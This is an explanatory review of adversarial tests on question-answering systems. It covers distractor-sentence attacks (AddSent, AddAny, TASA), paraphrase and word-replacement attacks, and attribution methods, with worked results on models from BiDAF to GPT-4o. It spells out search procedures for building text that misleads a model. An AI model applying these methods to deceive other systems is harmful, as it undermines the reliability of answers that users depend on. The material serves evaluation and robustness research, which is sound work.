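# Question-answering systems under adversarial rewording and distractor text: how much of their failure comes from ignoring context

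## What does it mean for a question-answering system to ignore its context?

Question answering is the branch of natural language processing that deals with programs that answer questions in ordinary language. In its reading-comprehension form, the program receives a question and a passage and must return the answer the passage supports. For example, given a paragraph on meteorology and the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", it should return "gravity". Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly shown that programs with high scores on such tests give wrong answers when someone adds a misleading sentence to the passage or rewords the question. Researchers often explain these errors by saying that the program ignored its context. They have used that phrase for at least three different faults, only one of which involves making no use of the text.

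### Copied answers and written answers

The earlier experiments mostly concern extractive question answering, in which the program answers by copying a span of words from the passage. The usual dataset is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *SQuAD* (2016). Paid online workers wrote 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlighted each answer in the paragraph. The instructions encouraged them to use their own words, and the interface blocked copying from the paragraph, so a question's exact wording may not appear next to its answer. When Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 questions by hand, 64.1% differed in structure from the sentence containing the answer, and 33.3% required matching a synonym. Only 13.6% required combining several sentences.

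BiDAF, a neural network from 2016 that appears in many of these experiments, estimates where in the text the answer starts and ends and returns the words in that span, so its answers can contain only words from the text.

Large language models can often answer a question without being given any text, using facts they learned in training. Papers call the knowledge behind such a closed-book answer parametric, because it is stored in the model's parameters. In practice, a search component usually supplies text as well, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes four steps: the system splits documents into chunks, fetches the chunks closest to the question, ranks them again to keep the most relevant, and passes those to the language model with the question. The context is all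 the text the model receives besides the question, and much of it may be irrelevant. The passage is the part of the context that contains the right answer. A distractor is added text that leaves the right answer unchanged but may mislead the model.

The shift from copying answers to writing them makes it harder to show that a system ignored its context. A copied answer must come from the passage, but a written answer that agrees with the passage may come from either the passage or memory. One that disagrees may be a misreading of the passage or a recollection.

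### Exact match and F1

Rajpurkar and colleagues scored answers in two ways. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer once punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the" are gone. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of words in the given answer that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of words in the reference that the given answer contains, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

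F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "Denver Broncos" and the model answers "Broncos". The one word it gave is correct, so precision is 1. It gave one of the two words in the reference, so recall is 0.5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts, and a dataset's score is the average over its questions.

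Both measures give low scores to some answers that a person would accept, so a low score does not by itself show that a model misread anything. Human readers reach only 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the SQuAD test set, mostly because they disagree about where an answer ends. For example, one picks "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Language models also lose points by answering in whole sentences. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter model on questions it could not answer from memory, with a passage containing the answer string. Exact match was 14.6%, and accepting wordy and partly matching answers would have raised it to about 21%. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a method for repairing errors in retrieval systems, has a separate "format error" class for answers that are right in meaning but fail exact match.

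### The Super Bowl example

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, illustrated the problem with a paragraph on Super Bowl 50. According to the paragraph, Peyton Manning, at 39, is the oldest quarterback ever to play in a Super Bowl, and the previous record belonged to John Elway, who won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. When asked "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?", an ensemble of BiDAF models answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added one sentence, generated by rules and corrected by online workers: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The ensemble changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

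The new sentence has no bearing on the question. It gives a jersey number where the question asks for an age, and it concerns another game. It does share "quarterback" and "Bowl" with the question, and its numbers are close to the ones the question mentions. A model could get this question wrong in four ways:

- It never uses the passage. It names whichever quarterback it associates with that game from training, and would name the same one if the passage were about rainfall.
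- It overlooks words of the question. If "Super" and "XXXIII" carry no weight, a quarterback in any Bowl will do.
- It reads the passage but takes the answer from the wrong sentence, and returns "Jeff Dean" or "Peyton Manning".
- It finds the right sentence but copies the wrong words. It might return "Broncos", Elway's team, or "John Elway, who led the Broncos to victory", which contains the answer and earns an F1 of 0.44.

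Only a model that never uses the passage ignores its context in the strict sense: the content of the text makes no difference to what it answers. The Jeff Dean error cannot be a case of this. The name occurs in the added sentence and nowhere else in the paragraph, so the model must have drawn on that sentence to return it. Jia and Liang found the same pattern across the four models they studied most closely. In 96.6% of the cases where a right answer turned wrong, the new answer came from the added sentence. (When human readers slipped, only 27.3% of their wrong answers came from it.)

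A single error can involve both overlooking words in the question and choosing the wrong sentence. The answer shows that the model chose the wrong sentence, but the overlooked word is a proposed cause, and confirming it requires examining how the model arrived at its answer.

### How authors use the phrase

Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, uses the strict sense when saying that language models often ignore the text they receive because it can conflict with what they memorised. How often this happens depends heavily on the set-up. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed the context in roughly 94–100% of cases when they received a single source and nothing explicitly activated their competing knowledge.

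The obvious way to test whether a system ignores its context is to remove the passage. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) replaced each SQuAD passage with random words and scattered the answers to its questions among them. In this question-only test, the extractive model QANet scored an F1 of 4.0, compared with 79.1 on the original data. With the real passage and a random question, it scored 14.8. They attribute the low question-only score to the requirement that models select a span, which forces them to consider the passage.

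Other datasets require less use of the context. The Children's Book Test asks for the word missing from a sentence that follows a 20-sentence extract, with ten candidates to choose from. For missing verbs, one model reached 55.7% without a usable extract and 52.5% with the real one. Results like this show how well a model can do without the passage, but they don't show that a model given the passage ignores it.

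For language models, it is harder to tell whether they ignore context in the strict sense, as Pandey's results show. Among the models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, 61–73% of the failures on passages containing the answer string were "irrelevant generation", output with no meaningful overlap with the passage. Pandey concludes that the models ignore the context completely. But the same passages also made these models fail on 42–57% of the questions they had answered correctly without one, so the passages must have had some influence. Perhaps extra text disturbs small models even when they don't use its content, since for the models below 7 billion parameters, passages containing the answer string did not do significantly less damage than ordinary search results. Pandey also selected the passages by looking for the answer string, so some may contain the right words without supporting the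 answer, although leaving out the lowest-scoring 15% hardly changed the results.

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) describe models that "ignore important question terms". They calculated each question word's attribution, a score for how much it contributed to the answer, by measuring how the model's output changed as the input went from an empty question to the full one. In "Who did Kubiak take the place of after Super Bowl XXIV?", the word "Super" scored low. Adding a sentence about a man who replaced Jeff Dean after "Champ Bowl XXV" changed the model's answer.

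They also studied a model that answers questions about images. It correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, but gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were. It relied so heavily on the image that it kept 44.3% of its original accuracy when given no question at all. If the image counts as the context, this failure is close to the opposite of ignoring context.

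Text-only models can also answer some questions correctly without seeing much of the question. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) found that models did so when given only the first half of the question, its first word or none of it. Language models also misread questions. *Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering* (2025) describes a model that read a question about how old a patient must be for a defibrillator to be used as a question about how old the operator must be. In a sample of 50 errors sorted by hand, 15.3% of the labels were for such misinterpretations, and 20.3% were for using an irrelevant part of the retrieved text when a relevant part was available.

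*Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on company filings, calls that second kind of error, choosing the wrong text, "distractor evidence". The right chunk is in the context, but the model follows misleading chunks instead. This kind of error is also described as ignoring context. In *TASA*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) concluded that BiDAF and BERT, a pre-trained language model widely used for extractive tasks, "almost ignore the rest of the context" outside the sentence with the answer. When they cut each passage down to that sentence, F1 rose by 2.87 points for BERT and 4.37 for BiDAF.

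This finding alone is weak evidence of a fault, since few SQuAD questions need more than one sentence and removing the other sentences also removes wrong candidates. Cao and colleagues found stronger evidence when they restored the full passage but reduced the answer sentence to the answer and any content words, other than names, that the sentence shared with the question. BERT lost only 1.81 points of F1 and BiDAF gained 4.28. Models that can answer from such fragments are matching keywords, so they will be drawn to a distractor that contains the right ones.

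Copying the wrong words from the right sentence is a less serious but common fault. The statistical model that Rajpurkar and colleagues built as a first baseline picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time but reached only about 40% exact match. Retrieval systems still have a similar problem. In an error analysis for *TaSR-RAG* (2026), failures to extract the exact answer string from relevant documents made up 33% of reasoning-stage errors.

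Different meanings of "ignoring context" are easily confused. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) states that systems often ignore the context and rely on memorised knowledge, citing Kaushik and Lipton and Mudrakarta and colleagues. But Kaushik and Lipton mainly measured how well a model can score on datasets without using the full input, and Mudrakarta and colleagues measured neglect of the question.

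### Oversensitivity and overstability

A model is oversensitive, whatever the cause, if it changes its answer when the input changes but the meaning does not. *DuReader_robust* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a Chinese dataset, where the passage states that opaque amber costs two to four times as much as clear amber. When asked which of the two is more expensive, BERT answered "opaque amber". When asked which has the higher price, with the two kinds named in the opposite order, it answered "clear amber".

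Overstability means failing to respond to a change of meaning. Jia and Liang illustrate it with the sentences "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". An overstable model treats them as equivalent, so it may accept the sentence about Tadakatsu as an answer to a question about Tesla. The term can be confusing because the model's answer did change in the Super Bowl example. The model was overstable in that it still treated a sentence as fitting the question after "Super" was replaced with "Champ", which should have ruled the sentence out.

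A model that ignored its passage entirely would be extremely overstable. It would still answer "John Elway" if someone replaced Elway's name throughout the passage. Added sentences would not change its answers either, so its attack success rate (the share of right answers that an attack turns wrong) would be zero. Distractors therefore cannot expose this fault. To find it, an experimenter has to remove the passage or alter the answer inside it.

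## What happens when a distracting sentence is added to the passage?

If a model reads its passage, a distractor can show how it chooses among the sentences. Jia and Liang tested this by adding one sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph and comparing the models' scores before and after.

The added sentence must resemble an answer closely enough to mislead a model, but a person reading the new paragraph must still give the original answer. Jia and Liang considered rewording the paragraph instead, but most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and programs could not paraphrase reliably enough. A change of meaning is useful in an added sentence because a sentence about a different company or year does not contradict the right answer. They put the added sentence at the end because readers expect a paragraph's first sentence to state its topic, and a sentence in the middle might separate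 a pronoun from the name it refers to.

### How AddSent writes a distractor

Jia and Liang called their main method AddSent. They illustrate its four steps with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between words. It replaces names and numbers with a close neighbour in GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways lie near each other. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
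2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the right one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and chose one fake answer for each by hand. Any person's name gets "Jeff Dean", which is how he came to play in the Champ Bowl. The answer to the ABC question is a proper noun of no more specific type, and gets "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
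4. Five online workers each correct the sentence independently. Three more workers throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

This leaves up to five approved sentences per question. AddSent tries each of them on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer, so a model keeps its score only if none of them makes its answer worse. When the first step finds nothing to change, or the workers approve no sentence, the example stays as it was and still counts towards the reported average.

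Jia and Liang read 100 cases in which the BiDAF ensemble had switched from a right answer to a wrong one after a sentence was added. The added sentence could be read as answering the question in only one case, because the program that generated it had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven other added sentences had small grammatical errors.

### AddOneSent, AddAny and AddCommon

AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random. It never consults the model, so every model faces the same text.

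AddAny searches for any ten words, grammatical or not, that mislead a particular model. It starts with random words from a list of the 1,000 most common in English, then goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 words from the list and every word of the question, and keeps the one that hurts the model's performance most. If three rounds fail, it starts four more random sequences and searches them all in parallel for another three rounds. It stops as soon as the model's answer has no word in common with the right one.

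The search measures damage by expected F1:

expected F1 = Σ P(a) × F1(a)

Here P(a) is the probability the model assigns to a candidate answer a, F1(a) is that candidate's score against the right answer, and the sum runs over all candidates. Suppose the right answer is "Prague" and a model gives it a probability of 0.8, and the remaining probability goes to answers that share no words with it. Expected F1 is then 0.8. If a new word in the added text lowers the probability of "Prague" to 0.6, the model still gives that answer and its actual F1 is still 1, but its expected F1 drops to 0.6. The search can therefore keep that word and build on it, whereas actual F1 would have shown no progress.

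AddAny needs access to these probabilities and may query the model thousands of times for one question. Its output is usually gibberish made largely of words from the question. Nothing in the procedure prevents this text from contradicting the right answer, but Jia and Liang checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures and found no contradictions. AddCommon runs the same search but does not add the question's words to the list of candidates.

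### Results on sixteen models

The test set was 1,000 questions sampled at random from SQuAD's development set. Jia and Liang developed the attacks on four systems: BiDAF and Match-LSTM, another neural network from 2016, each as a single model and as an ensemble. The F1 scores were:

| Added text | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
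| None | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 |
| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

AddSent lowered the four systems' average F1 from 75.7 to 31.3, AddCommon lowered it to 46.1, and AddAny lowered it to 6.7. Jia and Liang then ran both sentence attacks on twelve other published models that they had not used during development. Across all sixteen models, AddSent lowered average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4, a much larger drop than human readers showed.

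AddSent makes several attempts at each question, but that explains only a minor part of the loss it causes. The sixteen models still average 46.6 under AddOneSent, which adds a single sentence chosen without reference to the model, so one such sentence is enough to cause about three quarters of that loss.

A model's score on the original questions was a poor predictor of its score under attack. The BiDAF ensemble scored 80.0 on the original questions and 34.2 under AddSent, while Dynamic Chunk Reader scored lower on the original questions, at 69.3, but higher under AddSent, at 37.8. The two versions of Mnemonic Reader did best under AddSent, at about 46. Jia and Liang suggest that a component linking distant parts of the paragraph helped the model gather all the evidence for the right answer, though they did not test this by removing the component.

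AddAny lowers scores the most, but it mostly exploits the peculiarities of a single network, so it reveals less about reading comprehension in general. Jia and Liang took the text each attack had produced against one of the four systems and tested the other three on it. On AddAny's word strings, the other systems averaged about 51 F1, against 6.7 for the systems the strings were made for. AddSent's sentences transferred much better. Scores on sentences chosen to fool another system ranged from 31.6 to 40.3, and every system did worse on them than on AddOneSent's random choices. A sentence that fools one system is therefore more likely than average to fool another, which suggests that the models share a weakness.

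### Which questions survived

Jia and Liang looked for this shared weakness among the questions that a model had answered exactly right before the attack. They compared the ones it still answered correctly under AddSent with the ones it got wrong, and found two notable differences.

Among the questions the BiDAF ensemble continued to answer correctly under attack, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it failed. The odds of the ensemble still answering correctly were therefore about 2.7 times as high for questions with such a match.

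The second factor was question length. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the ensemble's successes and 11.8% of its failures, so its odds of succeeding were about 3.6 times as high on these questions as on longer ones.

Both are what one would expect from a model that looks for the sentence sharing the most words with the question. When a question repeats a phrase from the paragraph, the correct sentence shares many words with it, and the distractor may share fewer because AddSent has changed at least one of the question's words. Length matters because a longer question usually has more unchanged words for the distractor to share. AddSent changed two of the six content words in the ABC question, so the distractor still shares "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution" with it. In a shorter question such as "Who founded ABC?", changing the name leaves only "founded".

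A reader who noticed that NBC is a different company would reject the distractor however long the question was. The pattern therefore suggests that these models gave too little weight to the words that had changed. Jia and Liang examined 100 failures by hand. The distractor changed a name in 75 cases, used an antonym in 33 and changed a number or date in 17, and some distractors made more than one kind of change. In one case, the question was "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption." and the model answered "corruption".

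This evidence is correlational, and other factors could explain part of it. A model may be more confident about questions that are short or worded like the passage, which would make it harder to mislead by any means. Some short questions may also have survived because AddSent found nothing in them to change. Overlap with the question is also not the only way to mislead these models. AddCommon lowered the average score by about 30 points without drawing on the question's words, except where a common word happened to occur in the question too. Allowing the search to use the question's words lowered the average by another 39 points.

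### The Twin Answer Sentences Attack

When Cao and colleagues reduced the answer sentence to keywords, BERT and BiDAF could still answer most questions, which supports the word-matching explanation. They also deleted words from the answer sentence, and then built an attack based on what they found. Deleting the names that the sentence shared with the question lowered BERT's F1 by only 4.2 points, while deleting the other shared content words, such as nouns and verbs, lowered it by 16.7. BiDAF's F1 fell by 6.3 and 24.5 points. Shuffling the keywords in the reduced sentence raised BERT's F1 to 2.9 points above its original score, though this figure is for the best of the random orders.

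They concluded that the models are biased toward matching keywords and paying little attention to who or what the sentence is about. The small loss from deleting names is not conclusive by itself, because a model may not need the name if the passage contains only one plausible answer. Adding a rival sentence with the same keywords and different names creates a second plausible answer, so the model needs the name to tell them apart.

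The Twin Answer Sentences Attack (TASA) makes two versions of the sentence that contains the answer. The first replaces the original and keeps the right answer, but swaps the keywords it shares with the question for synonyms. "Tesla investigated" might become "Tesla looked into". The second goes at the end of the passage and gives a false answer. It keeps the keywords but changes the names or nouns around them, so it might begin "Charlie investigated". The false sentence then resembles the question more closely than the true one does.

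TASA works automatically, using only the model's outputs. It first replaces pronouns with the names they stand for, so that each sentence can be edited separately. It then ranks the keywords by how far the probability of the right answer falls when each one is hidden, and replaces them in that order. After each replacement, it keeps the five versions that lower the probability most. A separate model discards rewritten passages in which the question no longer seems answerable, and another filter removes text that is clumsy or strays too far from the original meaning. TASA builds the false sentence through a similar search.

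Cao and colleagues tried it on five datasets and three models: BERT, BiDAF and SpanBERT, a larger relative of BERT trained to predict whole spans of text. The F1 scores before and after the attack were:

| Dataset | Average passage length (tokens) | BERT | SpanBERT | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 137 | 88.2 → 50.9 | 94.0 → 65.5 | 76.0 → 49.4 |
| Natural Questions | 153 | 79.3 → 55.3 | 83.1 → 64.8 | 68.8 → 49.6 |
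| HotpotQA | 232 | 75.7 → 39.1 | 81.6 → 60.5 | 63.9 → 49.2 |
| NewsQA | 599 | 65.6 → 53.5 | 73.8 → 64.9 | 57.6 → 47.2 |
| TriviaQA | 784 | 65.4 → 54.2 | 74.4 → 70.0 | 52.9 → 46.5 |

All three models lost the least on the two datasets with long passages, where a couple of altered sentences make up a small part of the text. On TriviaQA, SpanBERT lost about four points, and TASA did no better than two earlier automatic attacks. The scores before and after the attack do not cover exactly the same questions, because TASA could not produce a usable passage for every one. For BERT, it succeeded on 9,559 of 10,570 SQuAD questions but only 2,860 of 4,212 NewsQA questions.

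The two changes lowered F1 by about the same amount. Rewording the true sentence alone lowered BERT's F1 on SQuAD to 67.7, and adding the false sentence alone lowered it to 70.9. Doing both lowered it to 50.9, so the combined loss is close to the sum of the separate losses. The added sentence also had to contain a false answer to have its full effect. When it still contained the right answer, F1 fell only to 68.9, partly because the model could copy the right answer from the wrong sentence.

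Some of the loss is due to flawed passages rather than the models. Human annotators checked a sample of the SQuAD passages and judged that the right answer still held in 79.1% of them. Even if BERT lost every point on the rest, that would explain only about 21 of the 37 points it lost on SQuAD. The annotators may also have misjudged some passages. Still, we can be less sure that TASA's distractors preserve the right answer than that AddSent's do, because workers checked AddSent's before anyone used them.

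### Newer models

These results all come from models published between 2016 and 2020, which were small by today's standards and trained specifically to copy spans of text from the passage. Later evidence suggests that distracting sentences still lower accuracy, but by less in stronger models.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, tested ELECTRA, a pre-trained model similar to BERT, on AddSent's examples. Exact match fell 24 points, from 78.2% to 54.0%, for a version with 14 million parameters, and 17 points, from 85.5% to 68.9%, for one with 110 million. These scores appear to be averages over 3,560 examples, without taking the worst sentence for each question, so the closest comparison from 2017 is AddOneSent, which lowered the single BiDAF model's F1 by 30 points. The study is small, and its error counts are inconsistent with its accuracy figures.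 It lists 2,089 errors for the smaller model, but 54.0% accuracy on 3,560 examples implies about 1,640. Both versions are also far smaller than current language models, and they answer by copying text from the passage.

Tests on large language models often add whole paragraphs, so their figures are not directly comparable with AddSent's. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) used questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs, and added paragraphs that lead to a plausible wrong answer. Every model's F1 fell, and the losses persisted across different prompting methods. GPT-4 lost 14 points with four such paragraphs in the context, even though it had helped to generate the benchmark. Older models lost much more to a single sentence, but both the questions and the distractors were different.

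The effect also appears in more recent work on systems that retrieve their own text. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), a language model's accuracy on medical questions from the MedQA dataset fell from 35.1% to 24.6% when its context included adversarial passages. Conflicting passages reduced it to 22.8%, but that test differs from AddSent, which excludes any sentence that contradicts the right answer. The model was wrong on almost two thirds of these questions to begin with, so the result is weak evidence of how such passages would affect a model that knows the material well.

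Accuracy falls further when a search tailors the distractor to the model, as AddAny did. *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to write fluent but irrelevant additions to multiple-choice questions, each designed to make a particular wrong option more attractive. The search tried each addition on the target model several times, extended the ones that lowered the model's success rate most, and discarded any that changed the question's meaning or made it too long. Accuracy fell by about 45% on average across models that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the search, GPT-4o failed every attempt on 52.7% of a random sample of questions, though it may have already failed some of these without any addition.

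These questions came with no passage, so the models had to answer from what they already knew. The distraction could not have worked by resembling the right sentence, because there wasn't one. The 45% also describes questions that the search selected because a model failed on them. Like AddAny's 6.7, it measures how badly a model can do under a search designed to make it fail, and ordinary irrelevant text may do much less harm.

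## What happens when the question or the passage is reworded?

AddSent adds a sentence but leaves the question and the original passage unchanged. Other researchers have changed the wording itself. They keep the meaning the same to test for oversensitivity, and change the meaning or delete words to test for overstability, which some papers call undersensitivity.

Neither fault shows that the model ignored its passage. A model that answers "Who founded ABC?" and "Who was ABC's founder?" differently might be answering from memory, or it might be reading the passage and matching the new words to a different sentence. A model that gives the same answer to two questions with different meanings has overlooked something in the question, but it may well have found that answer in the passage.

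### Automatic paraphrases of questions

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, searched for paraphrases that change a model's answer and then for general rules behind them. They tested models for answering questions about text, answering questions about images, and judging whether a text is positive or negative.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) summarises the procedure. A program paraphrases an input the model gets right until a paraphrase changes the answer or an automatic similarity score falls too low. If the answer changes, the program records the replacement that produced the paraphrase as a rule, using either the literal words or a pattern such as "what NOUN" → "which NOUN". It discards rules that change the meaning, then picks rules that each break many inputs the others do not. A person then decides which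 rules reveal real bugs.

The resulting rules caused four times as many mistakes as the bugs that human experts found. This compares two ways of finding bugs and doesn't measure how often an ordinary paraphrase changes a model's answer. But a rule locates a fault more precisely than a single failed paraphrase can, because if replacing "what" with "which" changes the answers to many questions, little besides that substitution can be responsible.

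Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, built two sets of reworded SQuAD questions. The questions in the first set stay close to the originals, while those in the second use words that appear near a wrong answer in the passage. The second set therefore tests more than oversensitivity. Like an AddSent distractor, it increases the overlap between the question and the wrong sentence, but by changing the question.

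A later method for making BERT more robust helped much more with the confusing questions than with the close paraphrases. *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022) reports F1 gains of 4.2 points on the confusing questions, 4.1 on AddSent and 1.0 on the close paraphrases. The similar gains on AddSent and the confusing questions would be consistent with BERT relying too much on matching words in both. However, BERT may have had less room to improve on the close paraphrases.

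### Paraphrases of search queries

Generated paraphrases can be unlike anything a person would ask, so for DuReader_robust, Tang and colleagues started with questions people typed into the Baidu search engine. They retrieved existing paraphrases of each question, and online workers discarded any that had a different meaning. The passage and the right answer stayed the same.

The resulting test has about 1,200 questions. Tang and colleagues included half of them regardless of how models responded. They included the other half only because the paraphrase changed the answer of a model based on ERNIE or RoBERTa, two relatives of BERT. They then tested three models:

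| Model | F1 on ordinary test questions | F1 on paraphrased questions | Paraphrases that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.9 | 69.3 | 22.7% |
| ERNIE 1.0 | 80.5 | 73.9 | 19.9% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 84.2 | 75.2 | 16.4% |

Unselected paraphrases would presumably change fewer answers. The figures also suggest that some errors are specific to one trained copy of a model. If the ERNIE and RoBERTa models in the table were the same ones that did the selecting, then for half the questions at least one of them should have changed its answer, but their rates add up to only 36%. The selecting models were probably different versions, unless fewer differences count as changes in the published rates than in the selection.

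The models changed their answers more often when the paraphrase replaced more of the original words. A model that matches words between question and passage would be expected to do this, but a heavier paraphrase is also more likely to change the meaning slightly.

Tang and colleagues also wrote roughly 800 questions that resemble a misleading phrase in the passage. The three models did much worse on these, with F1 between 38 and 47. Part of this gap arises because the set includes only questions that a model had already answered incorrectly.

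### Replacing words in the passage

Li, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Deceiving Question-Answering Models*, left the question alone and replaced words in the passage. Their method, QA-Attack, first ranks the passage's words in two ways. One score uses attention, the weights by which a network determines how much each word influences its processing of the others. The other measures how far the model's confidence in its answer falls when a word is removed:

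I_i = log P(a | q, C) − log P(a | q, C without word i)

Here P(a | q, C) is the probability of the original answer a, given the question q and the context C. If removing a word lowers that probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the word's score is about 1.39.

QA-Attack puts the two scores on a common scale, adds them together and selects the five highest-scoring words. It then masks each of these words in turn and uses BERT to suggest two replacements. Among the altered passages that change the model's answer, it keeps the one with the largest effect.

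Li and colleagues report that replacing five words lowered F1 on SQuAD from 88.5 to 6.4 for BERT, and from 88.9 to 4.7 for T5, a pre-trained model that writes its answers. However, they give T5 an exact-match score of 5.7% after the attack, which is higher than its F1. That is impossible under the usual definitions, because every exact match also earns a full F1 score. BERT's exact-match score is also higher than its F1. When Li and colleagues ran TASA, an earlier attack by Cao and colleagues, for comparison, it lowered BERT's F1 on SQuAD to 15.3, whereas Cao and colleagues had reported 50.9.

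The replacements also don't always preserve the meaning, because a word that fits a gap may not be a synonym of the original. In one passage, QA-Attack changed "Richard I of Normandy" to "William I of Normandy" and "founded" to "invaded". The model's answer to who ruled the Duchy of Normandy then changed from "The French crown" to "William I of Normandy". The altered passage does place the duchy under William I, so the new answer follows the text and is arguably better than the old one.

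Another of their examples is a clearer case of oversensitivity. A passage about the film *The Strangers* said that its director "was inspired by real-life events", and the model answered "yes" when asked whether the film was based on a true story. After QA-Attack changed the phrase to "was influenced by real-life incidents" and changed a few words elsewhere, the model answered "no".

Rewording does far less damage without a search for the most harmful words. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, replaced words in SQuAD passages with synonyms from a large paraphrase database. The F1 score of one standard version of BERT fell by 9%. GPT-3.5's accuracy, measured as the share of its answers that contained a reference answer, fell by 4%.

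When whole passages were paraphrased, sixteen BERT-type models lost between 5% and 7% of their F1. Seven of nine larger language models lost between 4% and 6% of their accuracy, and the other two, both versions of Google's Gemma, lost 12% and 15%. These losses may overstate the models' weakness, because in a sample of 50 paraphrased passages that had led GPT-3.5 to answer wrongly, people gave the expected answer to only 48% of the questions.

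### How integrated gradients scores a question's words

To test for overstability, an experimenter needs to know which words a model is likely to overlook. Mudrakarta and colleagues found them with integrated gradients, a method for calculating attributions. It compares the full question, x, with an empty one, x′, and gives each part i of the question the score

IG_i(x, x′) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

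F is the probability the model assigns to its answer. The model represents words as numbers, so it can also process inputs between the empty question and the full one. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the empty question to the full one. At each point, the derivative measures how much F would change if only part i changed slightly. The integral averages these derivatives along the line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by how far part i moved.

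A small example shows why the method follows the whole line. Suppose the answer is F = x₁ × x₂, and both inputs go from 0 to 1. Partway along the line both inputs equal α, so the derivative of F with respect to x₁ is also α, and its integral from 0 to 1 is ½. Each input therefore scores ½, and the scores add up to 1, the full change in F. If we had used only the derivative at the end of the line, each input would have scored 1, for a total of twice the actual change.

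The attribution scores always sum to the difference between the probability the model gives its answer with the full question and the probability it gives with an empty one. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the scores sum to 0.8. An input that never affects the output gets a score of zero.

Mudrakarta and colleagues kept the passage, image or table the same in the baseline and the actual input. Their attributions therefore measure what each question word contributed when the model had the context, but can't show whether the model used that context. A low attribution for a question word also isn't always a fault. If a passage mentions only one hotel, a careful reader could find the right answer without the hotel's name.

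### Models that overlook the question

The model that answered questions about images gave its highest attributions to generic words, most often "color", "many", "what", "is", "there" and "how". When Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy. Its score without any question had shown that most of this accuracy came from the image alone.

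When the subjects of questions were then replaced with nouns that usually scored low, such as "tweet", "childhood" and "mornings", the model gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, although most of the new questions made no sense.

The same model was also oversensitive. Putting "in not many words" before every question lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 32.5%, while "answer this" lowered it only to 55.7%. Mudrakarta and colleagues had built the more harmful phrase from words with high attributions. When a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly with each of three such phrases, accuracy was 19%, compared with 46.9% for three phrases made of words with low attributions. Both faults in this model came from giving too much weight to generic words, so it responded to them even when they were meaningless and failed to respond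 when more important words changed.

They found a similar pattern in Neural Programmer, a model that answers questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations. Adding four phrases that carry no content, such as "in not a lot of words", before or after the question lowered its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, again counting a question as correct only if the model answered every version correctly. Phrases made of low-scoring words lowered it to 27.1%. On average, 36.9% of the operations it chose for a question matched those it chose for the same table with an empty question.

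Neural Programmer used its context, but not always sensibly. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", one of its operations was to take the first row of the table. This gave the right answer only because the table listed the countries in order of rank. Its accuracy fell to 23% on a version of the dataset with altered tables, including some with reordered rows.

### Predicting which distractors will succeed

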